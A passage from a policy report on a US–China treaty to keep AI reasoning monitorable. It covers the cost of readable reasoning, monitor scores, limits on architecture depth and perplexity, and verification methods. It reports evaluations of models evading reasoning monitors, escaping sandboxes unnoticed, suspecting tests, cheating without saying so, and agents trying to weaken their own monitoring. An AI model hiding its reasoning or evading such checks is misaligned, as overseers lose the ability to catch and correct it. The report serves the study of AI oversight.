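| Verification methods | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if the methods only confirm claims that both sides already know | Possible when work involves chips or visits to data centres | A partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct access to systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
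| Shared infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Depends on how much it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible if partners share ways to draw out a model's full abilities | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

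Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research is also well suited to joint work because a state is more likely to trust a method it helped develop. The partners could reduce the risk of a hidden flaw by developing the method openly and paying outsiders to find weaknesses in it. Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it.

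Sharing evaluation methods can be risky because a technique that draws out a model's full abilities, such as telling it to think step by step, may also help a rival make its own models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think testing systems of control and supervision avoids some of this risk. The United States and China could therefore compare methods for testing monitors without testing each other's best models.

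Existing contacts between scientists would help. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. The two governments have had much less contact. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so their ranking shows where rivals could begin with less risk but does not establish that the work would lead to a treaty.

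### A halt instead of a monitorability rule

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers far more than monitorability. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had learned to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system would share human values. On this view, reading a model's reasoning might reveal a danger without providing a way to remove it.

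Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². They would also locate existing AI chips and keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. The suggested limit outside those facilities is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

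Limits on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run at the lower limit could achieve what now takes a run at the upper limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient algorithms, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The restriction would presumably cover work on latent reasoning meant to get more capability from the same computing power.

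Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose to approach it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states. A monitorability agreement could be one of those early stages. It would be much less demanding for governments than the halt, because developers could keep building more capable models. It would also cover models that are already hard to monitor, which could remain in service under the halt because the draft mainly restricts new training and lets people keep using existing models.

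## How much monitorability costs, and how much of it is left

According to Delaney and colleagues, the need for a treaty depends on the size of the monitorability tax, but researchers have measured only part of it. They know something about what it costs to run today's models in a more readable way. The savings that developers would forgo by never adopting latent designs matter more to rival states, but researchers can only guess at their size. The newest models also became harder to monitor during 2026, and OpenAI, at least, says it did not intend this.

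### What OpenAI measured in 2025

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which describes OpenAI's 13 evaluations in full, provides the best measurements. To test a monitor, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did. Besides changing something in the model's surroundings, as described earlier, they use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a mathematics problem requires one of a handful of theorems, for example, a correct answer implies that the model used one of them. They also use programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The monitor then has to find evidence of the change, the theorem or the cheating in what the model wrote.

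The score for each test is the share of true cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. The score does not depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats constantly with one that rarely does.

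A monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions and clears 99% of good ones, which gives it a score of 0.98. If one action in a thousand is bad, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Someone has to review those alarms, or the developer has to accept that its software will block many good actions.

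Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when the model reasoned at greater length. Monitorability was quite low when the monitor saw only actions or a short chain of thought, and seemed high when the model reasoned with medium or high effort. Developers currently choose how long a model reasons when they deploy it, so a company can increase monitorability by paying for longer reasoning, without redesigning anything.

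To measure how much extra computing power monitorability requires, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, over a hundredfold range. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, ran each at several levels of effort, and compared their monitorability at equal capability. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. This helps to explain the trade-off described earlier, in which a developer gains monitorability by running a smaller model for longer but uses more computing power.

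OpenAI acknowledges limits to these results. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar work. More importantly for a treaty, every model reasoned in text, so the experiment could not show how much a latent design would save.

OpenAI also found ways to make a model easier to monitor that take less compute. One is to ask the model follow-up questions after it has answered and let the monitor read the resulting reasoning. This improved detection in preliminary tests, and a developer need only do it when a case looks suspicious. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when the monitor could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring all of the model's tool-using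 work for outside customers, as the company now does, comes at "significant compute cost".

### Guesses about latent reasoning

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on how much more efficient frontier models would be if they replaced text with latent reasoning. In an informal poll by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the median guess was a tenfold gain in efficiency, though the answers varied very widely. Delaney guesses that unreadable designs would prevail over any rule if they were more than about three times as efficient as readable ones. If both guesses are right, a rule against latent reasoning will probably fail.

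Neither guess is strong evidence. The poll collected opinions about a technology that nobody has shown to work at that scale, and its median hides how widely the guesses varied. Tenfold is also a high forecast by historical standards, because it exceeds even the Transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving. Delaney's guess at the threshold depends on both the technology and how hard governments would try to enforce the rule.

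Developers' behaviour provides some indirect evidence. Companies that spend billions on computing have a strong reason to adopt a tenfold saving, but no leading developer has announced a frontier model that reasons entirely in latent form. Outsiders can't tell whether the saving isn't available yet or the companies are holding back.

### The tax in months of lead

Officials who oppose binding rules talk about the American lead in months, so it helps to express the tax in the same unit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a rule multiplies a developer's costs by *T*, and costs fall by a factor of *R* each year, the developer needs this long to get back to where it would have been:

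months of delay = 12 × ln *T* ÷ ln *R*

If *R* is 13, a threefold tax amounts to about 5 months of progress and a tenfold tax to about 11. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, and Scher and colleagues had estimated about six months in 2025. On these figures, if only the United States adopted the rule, a threefold tax would use up most of its lead and a tenfold tax would put it behind China.

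The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates a much faster fall. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a threefold tax | Delay from a tenfold tax | Tax that uses up a six-month lead | Tax that uses up a nine-month lead |
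|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (training computation) | 12 months | 25 months | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 13-fold (typical benchmark score) | 5 months | 11 months | 3.6-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 80-fold (one science test) | 3 months | 6 months | 9-fold | 27-fold |

The middle row depends on four assumptions. The first is that the falling cost of an old result measures progress at the frontier, although a company can often reproduce a known capability cheaply long before anyone can extend it. The second is that the Chinese developers master latent designs at once and get the full saving, which is unlikely for a new technology. The third is that the tax stays the same size, and the fourth is that both countries have equal computing power. A country with more chips could make up for some of the tax by running more of them, and would then lose money instead of time. The fourth assumption therefore overstates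 the delay for the United States and understates it for a country that is short of chips.

The calculation also applies only to a country that acts alone. The months of delay measure *r* from the earlier two-state illustration, which is the position a state loses to its rival by acting alone but keeps under a joint rule. A delay of five or six months is therefore a good reason to seek China's participation rather than to abandon monitorability altogether.

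### The decline in 2026

At the start of 2026 the evidence on written reasoning was fairly encouraging. In its 2025 study, OpenAI examined two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that the training did not materially reduce monitorability, and raised it in the early stages. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that monitoring would become less reliable if models learned to change their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

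OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September ended much of this optimism. The company reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. According to the trade publication Forkast, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 60.9% of tests, against 16.1% for Sol at the same length of text. This is a loss for anyone who relies on the text to catch misbehaviour, though Forkast treats it as an improvement. When researchers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, whereas it had caught nearly all of Sol's.

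Those last figures describe what Astra can do when instructed, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. But a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags for that reason alone, so the comparison is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be if the two models were equally monitorable.

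UK AISI tested the model independently and reached a similar conclusion about its monitorability. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Astra "can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to The Stack. In his essay, published three days after the release, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

Press reports attribute the decline to a new technique in Astra's design, but OpenAI disputes this. Axios reports that Pachocki predicts models' thoughts will keep getting harder to monitor. If the press reports are right, a rule against one kind of architecture might have prevented much of the decline, but if OpenAI is right, it might have prevented very little.

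Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, which makes it harder to blame the decline on one company's design. Comparisons with earlier models can also mislead, because a model can lose some of its monitorability before anyone starts to measure it. Google found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more such control than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

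Google's safety report on Argon, which Cheng quotes, also isolates one cause of silent cheating. The company examined a small training run, separate from any product, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention in that reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure, that share stayed about the same. Developers can avoid this loss fairly easily by withholding the reasoning from whatever assigns the rewards.

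Anthropic's disclosures are more mixed. Its more powerful models' reasoning has become more faithful, but Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

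The broadest evidence of decline came from Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI in December. They had tracked the properties that make models monitorable since the institute's warning in May that oversight could erode. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the main figures:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing down any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems of about 6 minutes.
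- **Control of the text.** Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Evasion through actions alone.** Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model whose developer the institute did not name managed 32%.
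- **Awareness of testing.** In one evaluation before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs.

The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that harder misbehaviour is harder to hide. But the range of tasks that a model can do without writing anything has grown, and it may now include planning harm that would take a capable person half an hour to think through.

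It is less clear how long monitoring will remain useful. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably no longer serve the purpose OpenAI relies on it for, and says that no backup looks promising. UK AISI still finds monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. The reasoning has so far remained readable in some of the cases where it mattered. OpenAI reported that its agents' reasoning was transparent when they tried to alter their own activity records and weaken internal monitoring. The evaluator METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

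### If ordinary progress is the cause

The November 2026 study by OpenAI, described earlier, is the most direct evidence on why models are becoming harder to monitor. It linked a greater ability to solve problems without a chain of thought to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The main purpose of pretraining is to reduce perplexity, so a developer that wanted to stop this ability from growing would have to limit one of the main ways it improves models.

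The study's finding that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning need not contradict OpenAI's 2025 result. OpenAI measured how much monitors could learn from a model's ordinary reasoning, while the later study tested an ability that a model may have but seldom use. A model could reason well without text and still write everything down, so the later study is better evidence that the capacity for hidden reasoning is growing than that models are using it.

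Developers would have to give up more to remove some of these causes than others. They can avoid putting pressure on the written reasoning without giving up much, but avoiding a latent architecture means giving up whatever it would have saved. To avoid the effect of better pretraining, they would have to use a weaker base model and let it reason for longer, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. If better base models keep needing less written reasoning, the gap between the best model available and the best one that people can monitor will widen, and the tax will grow. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a tax that grew by half each year would add about two months to the delay every year.

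A simple ban on neuralese would then do less good. It would prevent the most complete loss of readable reasoning, but text-based models would still become harder to monitor. In the two-state illustration, with *d* and *s* both at 4, a joint rule is worthwhile as long as the tax is below 8. Suppose written reasoning becomes half as informative, so that *d* and *s* fall to 2, while the tax rises from 3 to 5. The tax now exceeds the new limit of 4, so even a joint rule would leave each state worse off. Higher-stakes uses of AI would push *d* and *s* back up, so whether an agreement becomes more or less worthwhile depends on which effect is larger.

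Developers also lose out when monitorability declines, because they rely on it. OpenAI calls it a core pillar of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. If its monitors catch less, the company must find other evidence or accept more risk.

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

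I(reasoning; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

Here *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that makes the answer certain removes the whole bit, and irrelevant reasoning removes none. The training uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool.

Bakker and Anwar's method improved monitorability in all three test models they tried it on, each of which had become less monitorable in a different way. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models that had not been degraded. If the method works at the frontier, the tax might be little more than an additional training stage. But a frontier model that no longer needs text to solve a 40-minute problem differs from a test model that has learned to write uninformative reasoning. Rewarding informative text may lead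 the frontier model to write more without making it depend on what it writes.

### What would settle the size of the tax

For a given level of capability, the tax is the ratio of two costs:

*T* = cheapest monitorable system ÷ cheapest system of any kind

If *T* is 1, monitorability adds no cost. To estimate *T*, a developer could train pairs of models on the same data, one that reasons in text and one that reasons in latent form, and compare what they cost to run at the same capability. It would have to do this at several sizes, with repeated runs at each size to separate a real difference from chance. It would also have to test the same monitor on both models, with whatever access to their internals the monitor can use, because a latent model would still be partly monitorable if researchers could read it in some other way. If *T* stayed low as the models grew, that would support those who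 think companies can solve the problem themselves. Any agreement would come under more strain with each generation if *T* rose with size.

Google DeepMind has worked on part of such a test. Its researchers developed ways to assess whether a new architecture still needs written text for hard problems, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They applied these to text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. They hope this will lead to standard practice for judging latent designs. The comparison would require a measure of cost as well as a standard test of transparency.

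A similar experiment could resolve the argument over Astra. OpenAI could train a smaller version with and without the disputed technique and measure how much each could do without text. Google's two small training runs show that such a comparison can identify a cause. OpenAI has a commercial reason not to publish the result, since a large effect would show every competitor that the technique works. A trusted evaluator could see the details and publish only how much of the decline came from the architecture, though even that would give competitors some information.

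Developers would have to repeat the comparison with each generation of models, because a latent design that saves little in 2026 may save a great deal after two years of improvement. They would also have to check the test results against behaviour in real use, since a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The most useful figure would be how often investigators of real incidents find misbehaviour that the monitor had the chance to catch but missed.

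## What rule states could agree on, and whether they could check it

A treaty on monitorable AI would need a rule precise enough for one government to show that another had broken it. The rule could limit the architecture of AI models, require models to pass monitorability tests, require developers to disclose certain facts, or cap models' capabilities until monitoring improves. The type of rule negotiators chose would largely determine what inspectors had to see.

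| Rule | When an inspector can apply it | What the inspector must see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on architecture | Before training | The design, and proof that the developer really uses it | Misses losses of monitorability that have other causes |
| Required test result | After training | The full model and the monitor | Invites disputes about the tests |
| Duty to disclose | At any time | The evidence behind the published figures | A bad figure has no automatic consequence |
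| Cap on capability | During or after training | Scores on a common test | Holds back useful progress, and developers can find ways round it |

### Judging a model by results

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a results-based rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026). In his view, the most important safety argument in developers' published risk reports is that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught, largely because they still need to work out the details in writing. He thinks latent reasoning and training against the chain of thought are dangerous almost entirely because they could undermine that argument. He would therefore test directly whether a model can carry out such sabotage without being caught.

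Under his rule, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even after researchers had tried hard to bring out its abilities. Researchers give the model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task while a monitor of similar capability watches it. They measure whether the model could deceive the monitor, not whether it would choose to. The monitor may use any technique the company uses in practice, including ones that read the model's internal activity. If the model completes the sabotage unnoticed, the company can improve its monitor or reverse the change that made the model harder to read.

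Hubinger thinks people who disagree about latent reasoning could all accept this rule. Someone who believes researchers will learn to read a latent model's internals would have a chance to prove it. If written reasoning stopped being informative, the rule would push companies towards other ways of monitoring. Hubinger would start with something weaker than a ban, such as a joint statement by the companies or a request for legislation.

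The most detailed reply is an argument for limiting architecture, mainly because of timing. By the time a company can test a finished model, its staff have put enormous effort into it and have strong reasons to release it. That pressure would bias every argument about whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether the test resembled real use. Retraining the model with an older architecture would be very expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial repair. Sabotage tests also cover only the misbehaviour researchers thought to look for, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice something unexpected.

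A defender of the results-based rule answers that getting a latent design withdrawn after clear evidence of harm is easier than stopping it beforehand. But the evidence may come too late if a latent design mainly affects how fast a model's unwritten reasoning improves. Suppose ordinary and latent models can both solve ten-minute problems without writing anything, and that with each generation the limit rises by 50% for ordinary models and 80% for latent ones. After one generation the limits are 15 and 18 minutes, a difference that a rough test might miss. After four they are about 51 and 105 minutes, and by then the developer may depend on the latent design.

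Other commenters question whether a ban on "neuralese" could work at all. One supports Hubinger's rule because the terms of a ban are too vague to enforce consistently. They also note that the rule is partly a cap on capability, since ordinary progress also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Another doubts the premise, because the agents in recent incidents had already escaped their developers' monitoring. In OpenAI's case, though, the monitor was not running.

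Disputes over testing would be worse between states than within a company, where people share the same facts and a chief executive can settle the argument. If a Chinese model failed a test that American researchers had helped to design, Beijing would have to trust a rival's judgment and write off a very large investment. Hubinger's rule also lets each company rely on its own monitoring techniques, so the country with better techniques could use models that its rival would have to withhold. That country could share its techniques to make the rule fairer, but the techniques might also help the rival improve its models.

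The commenter who favours an architecture limit would accept combining it with tests. The limit would settle part of the argument before anyone had spent the money, and the tests would catch problems that the limit missed. States would need a definition of a forbidden architecture that both sides would apply in the same way.

### Opaque serial depth

The leading candidate for such a definition is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, formalises the idea. It breaks a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each and defines depth as the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. The count restarts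 whenever the model writes a readable token.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step of depth. To add four numbers, a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the two results, so the depth is two. Adding 1,024 numbers this way has a depth of ten. Depth therefore measures how long a hidden train of thought could be, regardless of how much computing power the model uses.

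A simplified example counts each layer of a model as one step:

- An ordinary model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps before it writes a token.
- If the model passes information through the same layers four times before writing, as a looped design does, it can take about 400.
- If it feeds its internal numbers back to the start 10,000 times without writing anything readable, it can take 100 × 10,000, or about a million.

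Real figures are higher because each layer contains many operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and *S* is the number of tokens the model is reading. If *L* is 100, *d* is 8,192 and *S* is 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 8,600. Four loops would raise the total to 34,400, and 10,000 rounds of latent feedback would raise it to 86 million.

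Under the formula, ordinary growth also has little effect, because doubling *d* adds only four steps per layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models that they examined and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 times as many parameters. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A treaty limit of 30,000 would therefore leave ordinary designs plenty of room to grow. A model with full latent feedback would exceed that limit by a factor of nearly 3,000, so neither side would need a precise measurement to recognise the violation.

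The definition must also specify what counts as readable, or a developer could evade the limit with text that only encodes the model's internal numbers. Sheffield and colleagues accept a written step only if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, such as prose or computer code. They also require that the developer has not added new symbols without human meanings or directly modified the model to use its tokens as a different kind of data. Ordinary later training does not disqualify the text, even if it makes the text illegible.

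This permissive standard lets an inspector work out a model's depth before training begins, using the design, the training plan and the intended way of running the model. However, a model could satisfy the limit and still write nonsense. Depth also gives little warning when a shallow model learns from the outputs of a deeper one, or when several deep models switch from exchanging text to internal numbers. Redwood therefore wants companies to report depth alongside tests of monitorability and of what a model can do without writing.

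Astra shows that an architecture limit could allow a large loss of monitorability. Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A limit set at twice GPT-4's depth would have permitted a model that is much harder to monitor than its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra might still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, and that greater depth may have contributed to the decline in monitorability. But a limit loose enough for both sides to accept would mainly prevent a sudden leap to full latent reasoning, and would do much less to prevent gradual losses of monitorability.

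The measure could also cause diplomatic trouble. Two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are unusually deep for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's depth somewhat concerning, but attribute DeepSeek's to a flaw in their own definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations at full weight. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to insist on correcting this flaw before accepting any number.

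A disclosure rule could use the same measure without setting a limit. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish, among other things, the rough range of depths across their models. A company could state each depth as a multiple of a published model's depth, which would reveal little about the design. Redwood also suggests reporting how much a new technique improves what a model can do without writing, compared with how much it improves the model overall. That comparison would detect some losses that depth misses, because it works whether the cause is the architecture or the training. Governments that could not yet agree on a limit could use these reports to learn what limit would be reasonable.

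### Capping capability until monitoring improves

OpenAI's research links much of the growth in unwritten reasoning to better base models, which a limit on architecture would not restrict. A cap on the quality of base models would address that cause directly. Pachocki (2026) proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

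Pachocki does not specify where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), but OpenAI has published its own scores, which are logarithms of perplexity, for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, GPT-3.5 was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.2 for the latest models.

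Small differences in this score matter a great deal, and the score has begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluator METR, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its best score. At the new rate, it would take about four months. If diplomats spent a year negotiating such a limit, developers might pass it before the talks ended.

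Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on this one. The score reflects only pretraining, and much of a model's capability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also find better training methods while the limit held, then advance quickly once it rose.

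That shift could harm monitorability in particular, since reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A perplexity cap might therefore slow one cause of declining monitorability and speed up another.

Developers could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay under the cap. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing progress, and would include it in a wider set of limits. They add that Pachocki himself recognises that scores are hard to compare between companies, that they are remote from the specific dangers evaluators test for, that they leave out advances after pretraining, and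 that nobody knows how low they can go.

Comparison would be hardest between rival states. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, which works because other people's models cannot have trained on it. But OpenAI can't give that code to a Chinese developer, and a Chinese developer would have no reason to trust a score that OpenAI calculated. The two governments would need shared test material that neither side's developers had seen. They would also have to agree on which monitoring milestone would raise the limit, and would then face the same arguments about tests as under Hubinger's rule.

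### What an inspector has to find out

Under any rule that states chose, an inspector might need to establish how a model is built, how the developer trained it, and whether it is the model actually in use.

The architecture is the easiest thing to check once the inspector has access. The inspector can tell from the program that runs the model whether information returns to earlier layers in any form other than text. Sheffield and colleagues think current AI models can calculate a good upper limit on depth from an architecture's details.

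The training method is harder to check because the finished model may show no sign of it. Two models with identical architectures can differ greatly in monitorability if one developer rewarded harmless-looking reasoning and the other left the reasoning alone. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the training records, the code that assigned rewards, or honest answers from the people who ran the training. A treaty could leave out training methods and rely on tests of the finished model, but states would then have to settle the arguments about how hard to test.

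A state could show inspectors a readable model and run another one elsewhere, so inspectors have to link the model they examine to the work the data centres are doing. Even an honest state can show only what is in the data centres it has declared, and it cannot easily prove that it has no others.

### The tools for checking

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require the other side to allow inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report where they are or what they are doing.

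Most of these methods concern machines, and only a few reveal much about monitorability. The most useful is to inspect developers by interviewing staff, examining documents and training records, and perhaps reviewing code. This is also among the most intrusive methods, and Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which inspections that prevent cheating also expose secrets. Redwood's plan to rely on interviews with employees would avoid some of this exposure.

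Whistleblowers can reveal things that no satellite could, such as a decision to train a model in secret. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after the firm agreed to a $415 million settlement. A reward of that size might tempt an AI engineer, but a government determined to cheat could stop its staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person. Even then, an American engineer could speak with far less fear than a Chinese one, so Washington could reasonably complain that it learned too little and was more exposed than Beijing.

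The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a November 2024 report covers three tasks for states checking compliance with a halt or limit on AI development: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for large training runs, and testing one another's models. Inspectors could begin the first task almost immediately by visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. A more technical method estimates a chip's location from the delays in signals it exchanges with several servers around the world. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because a well-equipped state could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the replies.

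To check how a data centre uses its chips, inspectors could require it to keep records, and could then repeat a sample of the work on equipment that both sides trust. They could also measure electricity use and the traffic between chips, since large training runs need very fast connections. MIRI considers these indirect signs hard to rely on against a state that is trying to hide something, especially as developers learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

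### Why counting chips reveals little about reasoning

A model that reasons in text and one that reasons in its internal numbers (a latent model) can run on the same chips in the same building with the same power supply. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a country had and how much computation it had used for training would still not know which kind of model it had trained. A latent model would probably write fewer tokens for each unit of electricity, but so would a larger model that reasons in text.

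Chip tracking is therefore much better suited to a halt, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, than to a monitorability rule. It could still support such a rule, because training and running frontier models takes large numbers of chips. If states knew where the chips were, inspectors would know which data centres to examine, and a country that wanted to run an unreadable model in secret would first have to hide enough chips to run it.

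*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford study, similarly concludes that spies and satellites are unlikely to give reliable, continuous knowledge of the computations inside a rival's data centres. That knowledge requires the rival's cooperation. Intelligence work can still reveal the broad shape of a country's AI industry and help show whether its declarations are complete.

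### Testing a model without seeing it

According to the Oxford study, states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The study uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. For AI in weapons, it concludes that even five years of effort would allow only limited verification.

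Its main idea would let an inspector test private data without seeing it. Applied to a monitorability rule, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. While a developer's data centre runs a model, trusted equipment produces a cryptographic commitment to the code, the weights and the data. A commitment is a short string that fixes what the data are without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends selected data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
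3. The neutral centre checks that the data match the earlier commitment, so the developer cannot substitute a better-behaved model.
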